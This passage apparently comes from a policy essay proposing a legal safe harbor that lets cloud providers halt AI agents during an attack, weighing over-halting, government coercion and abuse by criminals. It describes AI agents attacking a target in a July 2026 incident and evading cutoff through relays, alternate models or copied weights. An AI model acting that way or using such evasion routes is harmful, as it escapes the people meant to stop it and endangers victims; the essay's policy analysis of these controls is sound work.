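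The two American clouds have acted within five hours of the start of the attack, compared with the five days OpenAI's agents had in July. This may stop the attack if the foreign server has only the agent's program and relies on a model running at the first cloud, unless the agent can switch to another company's model. If the server has a copy of the weights, the attack continues, and the hospital needs help from the foreign host.

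The design would have done less in the real attack of July 2026. Modal could have cut off the agents' relay, but not OpenAI's test environment. To reach the source, the law would also have to require each provider to check where a relay's instructions came from and pass that address to the next provider. This could work when the relay keeps good records, but the agents used several routes, and investigators might not have been able to trace them all within a day.

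The trigger also excludes some of the most serious worries about AI. A provider that learned of a model able to help design a biological weapon could not use this safe harbor, because nothing would be under attack yet. This is deliberate, because a cloud company is badly placed to judge such a risk. An order under something like section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would suit that case better. The design would add little when a developer owns its data centers, because the provider and the developer it calls would be the same company.

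### Too many halts

A provider that can't be held liable for shutting down a customer may do so too readily. Copyright takedowns give some reason for concern. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), found that nearly a third of the automated removal requests they sampled were of questionable validity. A host risks damages if it ignores such a request, but usually loses only someone else's content if it complies.

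A cloud provider has more to lose by halting a paying customer, and the design doesn't make it liable for refusing a request. It must also find supporting evidence in its own records, which it wouldn't find for most automated complaints. These differences should keep the number of halts down. They would restrain a provider less if it competes with the customer, because it might accept the lost fees to embarrass a rival. The rule against winning the customer's business would be hard to enforce when users switch on their own. Limiting the first step to a few machines is better protection, since a developer that loses 20 servers for three days is unlikely to lose many users.

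### Capture by the government

Officials could also use the safe harbor to get halts they have no power to order. If an agency informally asks a cloud provider to disconnect a developer, and the provider is immune, the developer may have nobody to sue. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this a realistic worry. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials can't coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. But the developer would have to prove coercion, which is difficult when the pressure came by phone.

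The law could deny a provider immunity for a halt the government requested unless the agency sent a signed, written request that included its evidence. The developer should also be able to sue the agency. These conditions would not stop an official from threatening a provider's military contracts, but a provider that gave in to an unwritten threat would lose its immunity, so its lawyers would have a reason to ask for the threat in writing. A government might also refuse to request a halt when the dangerous system is its own. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so section 8 has this gap too.

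### New targets for attackers

Criminals could exploit an emergency procedure by sending forged logs, impersonating a hospital or bribing an employee. They could also rent machines beside a competitor's, or break into the competitor's account, and launch a real attack so that the provider disconnects the competitor.

Cloud companies can already turn off any customer's machines, so this law wouldn't create a new technical switch, whereas building an off switch into every chip would. The new risk is that the law would make the existing switch easier to use. A provider could reduce that risk by calling victims back on a number it already has, requiring two employees to approve each halt, and testing both rules with fake requests during the yearly drill. These checks wouldn't help if someone stole a competitor's account and launched a real attack from it. The provider would be right to disconnect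 those machines, and the innocent customer would have to rely on the compensation fund.
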